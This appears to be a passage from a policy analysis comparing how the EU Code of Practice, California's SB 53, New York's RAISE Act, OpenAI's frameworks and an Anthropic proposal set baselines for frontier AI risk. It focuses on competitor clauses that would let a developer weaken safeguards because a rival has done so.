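The reference model must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the model. Its own models meet this condition by default, but for another developer's model the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. A company therefore cannot use a rival's closed model as the reference just because its published test scores look similar.

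The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from small differences that do not materially increase risk. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier. A new model with weaker filters could fail this last requirement even if the two models had identical scores.

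This test mostly ties new models to ones that companies have already found acceptable. The exception is models released before the Code, which need not have had a full assessment. A company cannot use one of these models in the test if it has reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable, but it might never have looked for such grounds.

### Foreseeable use

Under the Code, safety also depends partly on a model's surroundings. Companies should consider the software that others will build around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They must report their assumptions about how people will use the model and the conditions under which their justification would fail.

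The company has to update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's use changes materially, or if a similar model is involved in a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must usually send an update at least every six months. A rival's release is not on the Code's list of examples, but a company that relied on attackers having no comparable model should name such a release as a condition. The Code's deadline for updates is "within a reasonable amount of time", which may be too slow if the rival's model has no safeguards.

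CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. If so, its unclear baseline for weapons risk could spread along with its clearer rules for reference models.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, but it does not set one baseline for all their risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company could probably lower its safeguards without violating its framework if the framework already contained a competitor clause.

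The law does make one comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from information that the public can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the general-purpose kind behind chatbots). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. This is close to a pre-AI baseline, although it covers only information that a model provides, not attacks that it carries out.

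Williams and Freund include New York's RAISE Act among the laws built on companies' safety frameworks. Under that act, developers probably also have considerable freedom to choose their baselines.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU Code. It keeps the company's 2021 baseline for known biological and chemical weapons and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, remained the foundation of its approach. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would presumably still have to meet the standard in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That could limit how far it lowered them, unless it rewrote the standard at the same time.

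### Anthropic's proposal for a common standard

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal, written mainly for the US federal government, that would require large developers to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and let an independent evaluator review the result. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could fine a developer or block its next releases if either the developer or the evaluator found that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

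These enforcement provisions concern attributed risk and contain no exception for a developer whose rivals are equally dangerous. One suggested protection against abuse would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. In the two-developer game, A could then keep strong safeguards without losing customers to B, because B would need them too. This would address the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for not promising to meet its industry recommendations on its own.

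The proposal would also require a company to publish safety documentation if it gave the public a model with materially weaker safeguards than it had used for an earlier model of similar or greater capability. This would apply even if the company weakened its safeguards because a rival had done so.

Anthropic's proposal pairs these duties with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, whatever the source of the dangerous capability. These defences would reduce total risk even when the model came from a developer outside the law's reach. But the proposal lets governments choose between several forms of enforcement. Under the weaker ones, the agency might have to persuade a court before it could block anything.

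### Who could set a common baseline

Anthropic's policy suggests that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Until governments do this, it suggests that standards organisations and auditors could enforce common requirements by voluntary agreement. For example, such a body could keep a fixed set of 2023 models for every developer to use as a comparison, and test current open-weight models so that each company doesn't have to estimate separately what attackers can already do.

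The White House Accord of September 2026 might provide a starting point in the United States. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due in January. Auditors could check whether a company had established that a rival's safeguards were weaker. But the commitments are voluntary, and the standards for internal controls might not include a common baseline for risk.

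Competition law makes it harder for developers to agree on a baseline themselves. In September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. An agreement to use the same comparison models seems easier to defend than one to delay releases, because it would not directly limit what companies could sell. With commitments like Anthropic's, each company makes its own promise without a formal agreement. But the lawsuit is about public statements, so even separate promises to delay if competitors are careful might carry some legal risk.

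A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the baseline itself, since developers would then be following a rule instead of making a deal. It would still have to account for developers in other countries. Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries do not compete by weakening them. It also thinks companies covered by a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. They could plan their security around attackers outside the regime.
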